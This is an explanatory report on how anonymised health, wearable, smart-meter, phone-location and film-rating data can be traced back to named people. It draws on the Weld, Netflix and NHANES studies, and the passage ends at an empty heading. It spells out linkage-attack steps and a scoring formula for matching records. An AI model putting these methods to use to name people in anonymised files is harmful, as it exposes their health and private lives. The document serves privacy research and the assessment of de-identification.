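# Re-identification of anonymised health and smart-home sensor data used in machine learning

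## What anonymisation means and how a record is traced back to a person

Anonymisation means changing data so that the people in it can no longer be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This is easier to picture for a hospital table with a dozen columns than for sensor records, which may continue for years. A smartwatch counts steps minute by minute, a strip under a mattress detects every heartbeat, and an electricity meter logs a household's consumption every half hour. Companies and researchers remove the names from such records and use them to train machine-learning models. Re-identification means establishing which real person a nameless record belongs to.

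### From the sensor to the model

Maria Lind is an invented example of a person in these records. She wears a Fitbit, sleeps on a sensor bed and has a smart meter. The systems described below are real, but hardly anyone could be in all of them because the research programme is American and the meter is French.

Her watch sends its step counts to an account in her own name. If she joins All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, she connects that account to the programme, which copies everything in it, including years of data from before she signed up. According to *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease*, the programme removes direct identifiers and moves all dates by a random number of days between 1 and 365, but keeps the steps per minute. According to *Comparative analysis of fatigue and mental health in sexual and gender minority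 cancer survivors*, a study that used the same programme's data, the programme also removes free-text answers, causes of death and any location finer than a three-digit US postcode. Before they can log in, researchers must verify their identity, take a training course and sign a code of conduct that forbids re-identification.

They can still see a great deal after that. Patten, Preble and colleagues (2026), in *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset*, count 59,018 people with Fitbit data spanning 14 years, of whom 25,877 also gave health records, genome data, physical measurements and survey answers. The date shift also doesn't seem to apply everywhere. In the programme's Controlled Tier, Patten and colleagues could see daily steps fall in March and April 2020 as the pandemic arrived, a pattern that a random shift of up to a year would have blurred.

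*BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the Eight Sleep Pod, a commercial bed product with a sensor strip that records the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat and breath. The company de-identifies the signal only after it reaches cloud storage. Kjaer and colleagues trained a model on about two million hours of recordings from 136,575 sleepers. Their method pairs one minute of a sleeper's signal with another minute from the same sleeper on a different night, up to 90 days away. It adjusts the model to produce similar outputs for those two minutes and different outputs for other people's. Each output is an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents one minute of signal. Names can be removed from the data, but the method still needs a way to link each sleeper's nights, and it trains the model to distinguish between people.

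Further models use the embeddings to produce the outputs. One estimates a sleeper's age with an average error of 3.26 years. Another ranks people by how likely they are to have diabetes. Given one sleeper who reports the disease and one who does not, it ranks the one who reports it higher about 85% of the time. A customer or doctor who uses only the finished system sees results like these but not the recordings.

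If Maria lived in France, her meter would measure her power use every half hour to the nearest watt and send the readings to a central server. Voyez, Allard and colleagues worked with Enedis, the grid operator that collects these readings, on *Unique in the Smart Grid* (2022). They point out that the supplier that bills her, the maker of any smart plug she has bought, and anyone who gets into her web portal account also see the readings. Grid operators remove the names when they share the data with outsiders.

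In each case, the names are removed from a copy of the data. Fitbit still has Maria's account and the supplier still has to bill her, so a named version of much the same record exists elsewhere.

### A table and an attack on it

Suppose a study of sleep and exercise releases this file, which is invented.

| Code | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Steps on 3 March | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
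| P01 | 1961 | F | 4021 | 6,112 | Sleep apnoea |
| P02 | 1961 | F | 4027 | 9,480 | None |
| P03 | 1966 | M | 4021 | 5,230 | Diabetes |
| P04 | 1968 | M | 4025 | 8,905 | Diabetes |
| P05 | 1983 | F | 4033 | 9,871 | Asthma |
| P06 | 1987 | F | 4038 | 4,346 | None |

The study has replaced each name with a code, which is called pseudonymisation. One person's records stay linked to each other, and whoever keeps the key can turn the codes back into names. Changing the codes every week gives stronger protection, but *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) found that households remained re-identifiable. De-identification is the wider American term for removing or altering identifying fields and, like pseudonymisation, it does not guarantee that a file is anonymous. Under US health rules, an organisation can either delete 18 listed kinds of identifier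 or have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is minimal (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, 2025).

Birth year, sex and postcode are the trouble here. They are quasi-identifiers, details that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. To exploit them an attacker needs auxiliary data, meaning named or linkable information from somewhere else. Say it is the membership list of a walking club, with one line that reads Maria Lind, 1961, F, 4021. The linkage attack then goes like this:

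1. Find the columns that both files have. Here those are birth year, sex and postcode.
2. Take Maria's values from the club list.
3. Strike out every row of the release that disagrees with them. Birth year alone leaves P01 and P02, postcode alone leaves P01 and P03, and sex alone leaves four rows. All three together leave P01.
4. Write Maria's name next to P01, and read off her sleep apnoea and whatever else the study filed under that code.

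Step 4 can still identify the wrong person. P01 is the only woman in the file who was born in 1961 and lives in 4021, but several women born that year may live in the postcode, and the one who joined the study may not be Maria. In statistical terms, P01 is unique in the sample but may not be unique in the population. To be sure that P01 is Maria, the attacker must know that Maria took part or have a list of everyone in the postcode.

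### Hiding in a group, and why long records prevent it

The classic defence is to make rows look alike. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a release as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. The invented file meets this definition with k = 2 if the study gives only the decade of birth and the first three digits of the postcode.

| Code | Born | Sex | Postcode | Steps on 3 March | Condition |
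|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | 1960s | F | 402* | 6,112 | Sleep apnoea |
| P02 | 1960s | F | 402* | 9,480 | None |
| P03 | 1960s | M | 402* | 5,230 | Diabetes |
| P04 | 1960s | M | 402* | 8,905 | Diabetes |
| P05 | 1980s | F | 403* | 9,871 | Asthma |
| P06 | 1980s | F | 403* | 4,346 | None |

Maria's line in the club list now matches both P01 and P02, so an attacker who picks one of them is right half the time. The two men are less protected because they both have diabetes. Anyone who knows that a certain man is one of the two learns his illness without having to work out which row is his. The example table in Sweeney's paper has the same weakness, since the two Black women born in 1965 both have hypertension.

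The steps column is a bigger problem because if Maria shares her daily count with friends on an app, one of them can search for 6,112 and find her record, P01. Sweeney assumed that whoever releases the data can tell which columns also appear elsewhere, but acknowledged that a wrong guess leaves the data less anonymous than intended. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, was more pessimistic and argued that any field an employer or other party partly knows can serve as a quasi-identifier, which in sensor data could mean every reading.

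So the study has to blur the step counts as well. A band of 5,000 to 10,000 covers the first two pairs, but the last pair needs a band from zero to 10,000, which is of almost no use to a researcher. These bands cover only one day, while a year of steps per minute has 525,600 values, and two people who fall into the same band today will often fall into different ones tomorrow.

Aggarwal put numbers on this. Imagine a publisher so strict that it reduces every reading to a single fact, whether it lies above or below the median. With *d* readings there are 2^*d* possible patterns of above and below. If the readings are independent, each of *N* people has a chance *x* = 1/2^*d* of showing any given pattern. The chance that a pattern which fits somebody fits at least two people is then

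P = 1 − *N·x*·(1 − *x*)^(*N* − 1) / [1 − (1 − *x*)^*N*].

For 300 million people, roughly the US population when Aggarwal wrote, P is above 99% with 25 readings, about 46% with 28 and under 0.5% with 35. A meter that takes a reading every half hour reaches 35 in less than a day.

Real readings are not independent, since one half hour of low use tends to follow another, so it should take more of them to single out a home. But publishers also keep far more detail about readings than whether each one is above or below a cutoff. Using half-hourly electricity records from about 2.5 million French homes, Voyez and colleagues found that one reading singles out almost no homes, while five in a row, covering two and a half hours, single out more than 90% of them.

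They also tried rounding the readings. When rounded to the nearest 100 watts, seven consecutive readings still single out 40% of homes. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt reduces the share to about 0.5%, or some 12,500 homes. But they report that the vast majority of readings lie between 500 and 1,500 watts, so most of them become 1 when rounded to the kilowatt. This leaves little information for forecasting demand street by street or training a model to recognise a heat pump.

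*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) argues, in effect, that coarsening everyone's data by the same amount is a clumsy way to protect it. Good k-anonymity groups records that are already similar and masks only those that stand out. On the paper's dataset, 2-anonymity led to fewer re-identifications than the safest uniform coarsening and lost less information. This seems right for tables with few columns. But Aggarwal had also analysed grouping similar records, and it fails on records with many columns for a different reason. As the number of columns grows, a record's nearest neighbour ends up almost as far away as its farthest one, at least under fairly general assumptions about the data. The record then has no similar record to be grouped with, and merging it with a dissimilar one removes most of what distinguished the two.

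### Matching a record and naming a person

Even if a home's readings are unique in the French data, an attacker still needs the same two and a half hours of readings from a source that includes a name to identify the household. Much writing on this subject treats being unique in a dataset as the same as being identified.

Record matching means showing that two nameless recordings from the sensor bed come from the same sleeper. Kjaer and colleagues test their model on this task, which they call identity retrieval, without using anyone's name. Attribute inference means using a model to estimate a sleeper's characteristics from a recording, for example that the person is about 60 and probably diabetic. It doesn't require a name either. Membership inference means working out from a trained model's behaviour whether Maria Lind's nights were in its training data. Re-identification takes place only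 when someone attaches a name, such as Maria's, to a record.

The outcomes do not come in a fixed order, and one can do harm without the others. A company that already holds Maria's named account can run a diabetes model on her overnight recordings without having to re-identify her. A stranger with a downloaded research file may be able to match her recordings to each other almost perfectly without ever finding out who she is.

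In their review of clinical data sharing, Hallaj and colleagues coined the term "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where software finds a pattern distinctive enough to single somebody out but has no outside identifier to attach to it. They class all the published results in their table this way. The listed accuracies run from 55.8% to 97.4% for wearable devices, from 91% to 100% for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and from 95% to 99% for images of the retina, and one study of continuous glucose monitors reached 86.8%. The heart studies all used public databases that contain no names or other protected identifiers, so they could not have named anyone. Some of the results listed for wearable devices did not come from watches. One study used an intensive care database and another used a collection of heart sounds.

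The looser usage is still common. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) write in *Sharing digital health data responsibly* that one day of raw wrist motion data was enough to "re-identify individuals with 96% accuracy". To name a stranger this way, an attacker would need another wrist recording from the same person, labelled with their name.

Hallaj and colleagues think the last step is unlikely as long as only the original investigators hold the names, but they add that companies with their own identifying data are a separate danger. That danger deserves more weight for data from watches, beds and meters than for hospital heart traces, because millions of people have a Fitbit account in their name, while few have a named electrocardiogram stored outside the clinic.

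### How many candidates, and whether the target is among them

An accuracy figure for matching also depends on how the researchers set up the test. The usual design is a closed-set test. The researchers take one record, compare it with a pool of candidates that is certain to contain the right person, and check whether the best match is correct. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, call the average success rate correctness. For matching on exact values they define it as

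κ = (1/*n*) Σ 1/|S(*x*)|,

where *n* is the number of records and |S(*x*)| is the number of records that look the same as record *x*, itself included. On birth year, sex and postcode, the first invented table has a correctness of 1, because every row is different. The 2-anonymous version has a correctness of one half.

A match is less likely to be correct in a larger pool, because the pool contains more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises how this happens in face recognition. As a gallery grows, the scores of the best wrong matches rise, while the scores of the right matches stay about the same. How quickly accuracy falls is hard to guess from a small test. In an example that Rocher and colleagues use to illustrate their forecasting method, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, and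 the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%.

Other techniques stay far more accurate as the number of candidates grows. The same method predicts that one face-recognition system would pick the right person out of 7.53 billion 62% of the time, whereas recognising authors by their writing style gets much worse once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. *Expanding the attack surface*, a study of location and grocery-shopping records, found that re-identification accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew. Rocher and colleagues checked their forecasts for machine-learning methods against faces, location traces, phone contacts and texts, and were off by about 10 percentage points when they predicted for a pool ten times larger. They did not test heartbeats or wrist movements. It is still unclear how quickly accuracy falls for those signals, and a high score among a few dozen volunteers does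 not show how well they would identify someone in a much larger group.

The attacker does not have to search the whole population, though. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* used match rates that another team had measured on 157 people to simulate matching in larger pools, with the Pittsburgh area as its example. An attacker who knows only that the target is aged 20 to 49 has 865,000 candidates. Knowing that she is a Black woman aged 25 to 29 reduces that to 6,500. Quasi-identifiers like the columns of the invented table can be too vague to name anyone and still shrink the pool until a mediocre signal match is enough to identify someone.

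In an open-set test, the target may be missing from the pool, which is closer to what many attackers would face. For example, an employer might have named wrist recordings of all its staff and a research file that includes only a handful of them. A matcher built for closed-set tests returns the nearest record for every employee. Most of these matches are wrong however good the matcher is, because most of the employees aren't in the file. The employer can set a threshold to reject poor matches, which removes many of the false matches and some of the true ones. The share of remaining matches that are correct then depends on how many of the targets were in the file, which closed-set accuracy doesn't measure.

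Sometimes the attacker knows that the target is in the dataset. If Maria has told a colleague that she is in the sleep study, the closed-set figure is the relevant one for that colleague.

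## The first linkage attacks on hospital records, film ratings and phone locations

### The governor's hospital record

On 18 May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a degree ceremony, and local television showed the footage repeatedly. Newspapers reported that he had gone to hospital, had a stress test and left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. The state's Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for public employees, kept a file of such visits, with nearly a hundred details per visit, on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. The commission believed the file was anonymous without the names, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

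Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for Weld in the hospital file. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex, and the last three also appeared in the hospital file. Sweeney later said that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

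Birth date, sex and ZIP code together can identify a person because they have so many possible combinations. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, points out that two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, while the Cambridge voter list had only 54,805 people. Using summaries of the 1990 census, she estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code were likely to single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

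The case showed that a file without names could still reveal a named person's illness to anyone willing to spend $20, and it helped shape US privacy rules. The US health department cited Sweeney's Cambridge work when it proposed the rules in 1999. A hospital that follows their Safe Harbor method must delete 18 types of identifier. It may release a patient's year of birth but not the full date, and at most the first three digits of the ZIP code.

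### How sure was the match?

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) argues that the voter list could not have proved that the hospital record was Weld's. The list covered 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so a man who wasn't on it might have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, and the record could have belonged to that man. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%. The chance rises to 66% if there were 150 men, the lowest number that Barth-Jones thought plausible.

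These figures look too low. The list had already ruled out the other men on it, so only unlisted men could have made the match wrong. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of Cambridge's adults were unlisted. If so, about 60 of the 173 men were unlisted, and the same calculation gives 85%.

His other argument, that Weld was an untypical victim, is stronger. Anyone who had followed the news knew the hospital, the dates, the tests and the diagnosis, and could have found the record from those alone. The attacker also had good reason to think Weld was in the file, because Weld was a state employee who had just been in hospital. An attacker would know neither thing about a Cambridge resident picked at random. But the case also shows that the facts of an illness can work as quasi-identifiers, and colleagues and relatives often know such facts about people who are not public figures.

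The 87% estimate came down as well. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, started from census counts of men and women of each age in each ZIP code area. The census doesn't publish birthdays, so Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people of the same sex and birth year live in an area, the expected number who have a birthday to themselves is

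*n* × (364/365)^(*n* − 1).

For 174 people, this gives 108 who are unique, or 62%. For a thousand, as in a ZIP code full of students, it gives about 65, or 6%. Golle added up the results across areas and found that 63% of the population was unique in 2000 and 61% in 1990. Golle could not explain why Sweeney's figure was 87%, but suspected that the difference came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year groups.

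Golle also calculated what happens when the attacker knows less. The percentages are the shares of Americans who were unique in 2000.

| Known besides sex | Birth year only | Birth month and year | Exact birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit ZIP code | 0.2% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| County | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.8% |

Coarsening works very well here. Cutting the birth date down to a year leaves almost nobody unique, even with the full ZIP code.

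A later test gave some idea of how often such matches are wrong. According to Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA and health profiles. Of the 579 who gave their birth date, sex and ZIP code, the team named 241 using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's group, gives a range of 84% to 97%. Either way, gaps in the public records produced fewer false matches than a one-in-three risk of error would suggest.

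The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* warned against treating the result as evidence against de-identification. The warning seems fair, because the volunteers' profiles included full birth dates and ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor would have removed.

### Netflix and the value of obscure films

Coarsening demographic details does not remove all risk of re-identification, because records without them can also be linked to people. The Netflix file had no such details. In October 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films and published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. Each subscriber's record contained a code, the films rated, the ratings from 1 to 5, and their dates. Netflix assured subscribers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably could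 not reliably identify their own record, because the company had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, imagined an attacker who knows a few films that someone has seen, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she rated them. Some of this may be wrong. Striking out every record that disagrees, as in a linkage attack on a table, would then strike out the right one. So their method scores every record instead:

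Score = Σ *w* × [e^(−|difference in rating| / 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| / 30)].

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. (The printed formula leaves out the minus signs and absolute values needed for closer matches to score higher.) An exact match on a film adds 2*w*. If the rating matches but the date is a month out, the second term falls to about 0.37, and the film adds about 1.37*w*.

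The weight *w* is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so rarely rated films count for more. Knowing that the target rated a hit with 100,000 ratings leaves 100,000 candidates, while knowing that they rated a film with 100 ratings leaves 100. Under this formula, a match on the obscure film is worth two and a half times as much as a match on the hit. Nearly everyone's record has a few unusual entries, and Narayanan and Shmatikov found that the vast majority of Netflix records had no similar record in the file.

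The method then returns no match if the gap between the two highest scores is less than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This check is needed because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the target might well be absent. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by searching for a subscriber, deleting her record and searching again. In most cases the method found the record when it was there and reported no match after it was deleted.

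An attacker who knew eight of a person's film ratings, and their dates to within 14 days, could uniquely identify 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker still needed about three bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight candidates instead of 480,189.

A short calculation shows why a few ratings are enough to identify someone. If a wrong record agrees with a randomly chosen one of the target's ratings with probability at most *q*, it agrees with *m* of them with probability at most *q*^*m*, and the chance that any of *N* records does so by accident is at most *N* × *q*^*m*. With *q* = 0.1 and eight ratings, that is under 0.5% for a file the size of Netflix's. Each extra rating cuts this limit tenfold, which is enough to offset a file ten times larger.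 Adding light noise to the published data gives little protection, since it has the same effect as small errors in the attacker's memory of the ratings.

All these percentages describe attackers whose knowledge came from the Netflix records, with errors added. They show how little an attacker needs to know but don't measure how often attackers have that knowledge. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real outside information from public Internet Movie Database profiles, and reported that the matches revealed users' apparent political preferences. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists the outcome as two people re-identified out of 50, with neither match verified.

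### Four points on a phone record

Phone companies log which antenna handles each call or text, so they hold a rough record of where every customer has been. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, used fifteen months of these records for 1.5 million people to measure what is now called unicity. This is the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of points drawn at random from their record, where a point is a place and an hour. A person is singled out if nobody else in the dataset was at all of those places in those hours. With four points, unicity was 95%.

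The team then made the places larger and the time slots longer. Unicity fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. Taken at face value, this means data ten times coarser loses about a fifth of its unicity. Coarsening by a factor of 365, as when a publisher replaces a birth date with a birth year, would leave more than half of it. Golle's figure fell from 63.3% to 0.2% when birth dates were replaced with birth years. The results differ because a phone record has hundreds of points, so an attacker can make up for blurred points by learning a few more, whereas a person has only one birth date.

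Larger location datasets don't protect people much better. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that three points from a person's location record were enough to single out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. Two points were enough for 69% of people in the larger dataset.

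The 95% figure doesn't hold everywhere. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. It also found a much smaller share of frequent callers there than in the United States, and people who make fewer calls leave fewer points. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that four purchases singled out 90% of them, which is close to the original figure.

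Publishers still rely on coarsening. *YJMob100K*, a 2024 release of the movements of 100,000 people in a Japanese city over 75 days, groups locations into cells 500 metres wide and times into half-hour slots to prevent users from being identified. The 2013 results suggest that coarsening alone is weak protection. The release also withholds the city's name and the actual dates, which probably protects users more, because an attacker who knows that someone was at a certain station on a certain Tuesday must first work out which cell and day in the file match.

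As with the French meter readings, being unique in the file doesn't reveal anyone's name. The phone studies showed that four points known to belong to a named person would usually be enough to identify their record. Someone could get such points from dated photographs or from having lunch with the person, for example. The studies didn't measure how many people have four such points known to someone else.

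### Do these attacks show that de-identification fails?

None of these files would have met the Safe Harbor standard. The hospital file had full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, the Netflix file had exact dates, and the phone records had the hour and the nearest antenna. To learn what happens when publishers do follow a standard, El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 for studies in which someone had re-identified people, not just estimated the risk. They found 14, six of them on health data. Researchers had carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, mostly to show that re-identification was possible.

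On average, these attacks re-identified 26% of records, or 34% for health data. These averages mean little because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 5% to 48% overall and 0% to 74% for health data) and the high rates came from small databases. The publisher had followed a recognised standard in only two cases, one of which involved health data.

The US health department commissioned a test in which a team of statisticians compared about 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system with a commercial database of named people that they had bought. The hospital system checked the resulting matches and found that two were correct, or 0.013% of the records. According to Barth-Jones, the risk stayed below 0.22% even on the most generous assumptions about what an intruder might know. He concludes that nobody should worry about data that meets the US rules.

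El Emam and colleagues were more cautious, calling the evidence insufficient to show whether de-identification works. They noted that attackers may avoid well-protected data and that failed attacks may go unpublished. They also had a stake in the answer. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added to the original disclosure that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, and restated that all four co-authors did consulting work on de-identification.

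Narayanan and the computer scientist Edward Felten reply that low measured rates reflect weak attackers. The intruder in the health department's test had a marketing database but knew nothing about anyone's hospital stay. A patient's sister-in-law who knows about the operation and the complication that followed could look for both in the file, because Safe Harbor leaves in diagnoses and procedures.

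The review's own table partly supports this. It lists the attack on Weld as one record in 135,000. It also includes a 2006 case in which reporters traced one of 657,000 users of the internet company AOL from her search queries. Both rates are lower than the 0.013% of the Safe Harbor test because the attackers stopped at one person in each case. A hospital can use a low rate to estimate roughly how many patients a bulk attack would expose, but not to judge the risk to a governor or anyone else an attacker singles out.

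No test could refute this reply, because anyone can attribute a low rate to a weak attacker. The critics eventually need to show a stronger attack that works on data meeting the standard. For ordinary hospital tables, the evidence up to 2011 favours Barth-Jones on attacks by strangers with a bought database. It is much less reassuring about attackers who know the patient. It also has little bearing on records as rich as film ratings or phone traces, which have no short list of risky columns to remove, just as step counts and power readings are not on the Safe Harbor list.

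### The evidence since then

In *Re-Identification Attacks* (2016), Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary counted 55 successful published attacks across all fields, 40 of them since 2009. They included only successes, so the count can't show how often attacks fail.

*De-Anonymization of Health Data* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025), the most recent survey for health data, reviews 17 studies, selected from 1,170 search results, that tried an attack and measured how well it worked. The success rates range from at most about 1% in one study to nearly 99% in another, but they measure different things. The highest is for recognising people from their heartbeats in a public database. Others are for recovering missing parts of a genome or detecting whether somebody's DNA is in a collection, neither of which puts a name to a record. The survey also finds that success commonly falls as datasets grow. One team that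 matched photographs of faces to genomes was right 80% of the time in small groups, but less than 20% in groups of more than 100 people.

Aguelal and Palmieri think researchers still underreport failed attacks, as El Emam's team suspected in 2011. The successful ones are hard to check because only five of the studies offered their code, and one of those links was dead. Two more teams shared their code when asked.

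One study in the survey nearly repeated the Safe Harbor test with a more determined attacker. In 2020 Branson, El Emam and colleagues tried to re-identify the 500 patients in a clinical trial report that its publisher had anonymised under European and Canadian rules. They searched death records, Facebook and Reddit. After 170 hours they had six possible matches and little confidence in any of them. Even if all six were right, the re-identification rate would be 1.2%.

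That makes two such tests on health data in about ten years. Both had low re-identification rates and were run against tables or written reports. In *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few described re-identification attempts on patient data that they had to add cases from other fields. They excluded attacks on images and signals, which would include heart traces and wrist movements, because these would have made their method too complex.

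## Activity-tracker data from 14,451 people in a US health survey

A hospital or survey can follow the Safe Harbor rules and still release step counts. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, tested whether an attacker could re-identify people in such a release. They used data from 14,451 people and nothing that Safe Harbor would have removed. According to their abstract, machine learning re-identified about 95% of adults and 80% of children. This is the best-known result on activity data, but the paper's tables show that most of the matches came from demographic columns and that an attacker could have made them without any activity data.

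### The imagined employer and the test

The attacker in this study is an employer. A health-care organisation runs a weight-loss programme and stores the participants' activity data with their demographics and full health records. It removes the names and shares the file with the employer. The employer also has named activity data from staff who wore trackers in a wellness programme in return for cheaper health insurance. If Maria Lind took part in both programmes, the employer could look for a nameless record with similar activity and the same demographics, and then read her health record.

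No real employer took part. Na and colleagues used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a government programme that interviews and examines a representative sample of Americans. In the 2003–2004 and 2005–2006 rounds, participants wore an accelerometer on a belt at the right hip for seven days, taking it off to sleep or bathe. It recorded the intensity of their movement every minute. The test then went as follows:

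1. Na and colleagues discarded the weekend, when people move differently, and added up the minutes into 20-minute totals, which makes 72 numbers a day.
2. They put Monday to Wednesday into a training set, with each person's record number. This set plays the part of the employer's file, and the record number stands in for the name.
3. They sorted people by age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. For each combination of the six they trained a separate classifier, which only had to tell apart the people who shared that combination.
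4. They took each person's Thursday and Friday without the record number, sent it to the classifier for that person's demographics, and checked whether the predicted record number was right.

The researchers tried two standard algorithms, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which takes the most common answer from many decision trees. The random forest did better and produced the main reported figures.

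### What the demographics did

| Group | People | Demographics alone | Activity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2003–2004 | 4,720 | 81.2% | 5.9% | 94.9% |
| Adults, 2005–2006 | 4,765 | 80.3% | 6.5% | 93.8% |
| Children, 2003–2004 | 2,427 | 61.6% | 10.5% | 87.4% |
| Children, 2005–2006 | 2,539 | 59.6% | 11.5% | 85.5% |

Four out of five adults were matched on demographics alone. In the third step of the test, if only one adult in the survey has a given combination of demographics, her classifier has only one possible answer, and it will be right even if her activity data is pure noise. In a larger group, random guessing gets one person right on average, so the match rate from demographics alone (the correctness that Rocher and colleagues define) is the number of groups divided by the number of people. For the 2003–2004 adults, 81.2% implies about 3,830 different combinations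 among 4,720 people, or an average of 1.2 adults in each.

Matching on activity alone correctly identified 280 of those adults (5.9%). Random guessing has a one in 4,720 chance of being right for each person and would identify one person on average. Someone's movement from Monday to Wednesday is therefore a useful clue to which Thursday record is theirs, but it is far from enough to pick most people out of thousands. The choice of algorithm also matters a lot. With the same 20-minute totals and no demographics, the support vector machine didn't match a single adult, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a file is safe.

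Demographics alone matched 81% of adults and activity data alone matched 6%, but the two together matched 95%, more than the sum of their separate rates. Picking one person out of 4,720 by activity data alone is hard, but demographics narrowed the candidates to two or three people, who are much easier to tell apart. Adding activity data to demographics raised the match rate by 13.7 percentage points, which means it identified nearly three quarters of the adults whom demographics alone had left unmatched.

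Na and colleagues also ran the attack with age and sex as the only demographic data, and the match rate for the 2003–2004 adults fell to 32.0%. This is a limitation, as they report, but it is also the paper's best evidence that activity data identifies people. Seventy possible ages and two sexes make 140 groups of about 34 adults each, so age and sex alone would match about 3% of adults, and adding activity data raised that roughly tenfold.

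Activity contributed more for children, adding about 26 points. Their demographics vary less, because a child's schooling mostly depends on age and nine in ten of the children were born in the United States.

Later coverage left out most of this. Journal of AHIMA's *Privacy and Security*, a news item for people who manage health records, reported that the researchers had re-identified 4,720 adults and 2,427 children, everyone in the first survey round.

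### Coarser totals

Device makers had told customers that aggregated activity data poses no privacy risk. Na and colleagues checked this by repeating the attack with totals over anything from 15 minutes to a whole day. These are the results for the 2003–2004 adults:

| Length of each total | Activity alone | Both | Gain over demographics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5.97% | 94.3% | 13.1 points |
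| 20 minutes | 5.93% | 94.9% | 13.7 points |
| 1 hour | 5.61% | 94.0% | 12.8 points |
| 4 hours | 2.14% | 91.7% | 10.5 points |
| 8 hours | 0.74% | 90.6% | 9.4 points |
| 24 hours | 0.23% | 87.0% | 5.8 points |

The last column shows that hourly totals removed almost none of the gain from activity data, while daily totals removed more than half. For the 2003–2004 children, the gain fell from 25.8 points to 8.6. The paper concludes that aggregation over time did not reduce accuracy much, but this is misleading because it relies on the column for both demographics and activity data. In that column, 81.2 of the 87.0 points come from demographics, which aggregation does not affect.

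A plausible reason is that hourly totals still show when a person gets up, commutes and goes to bed. Na and colleagues suspect this because the survey recorded local time, but they could not test what happens without it. Timing can identify people on other devices too. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of smartphone logs, matched 18.5% of 243 people and 8.3% of 1,467 people from the times at which they used their phones, without data on which apps they opened.

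Publishing hourly totals is therefore a poor choice, because it removes the detail researchers need to study bouts of brisk walking and protects almost nobody. Dropping income, education, ethnicity and birthplace cuts the match rate from 95% to 32% and leaves the activity data intact, but researchers studying health inequality need those columns. A third option, which Na and colleagues recommend, is to add up the activity of several people with very different demographics. This would protect people better, but it leaves no individual records to train a model on, and even group totals have no formal privacy guarantee unless the publisher adds noise, as in differential privacy.

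### Why a real employer would do worse

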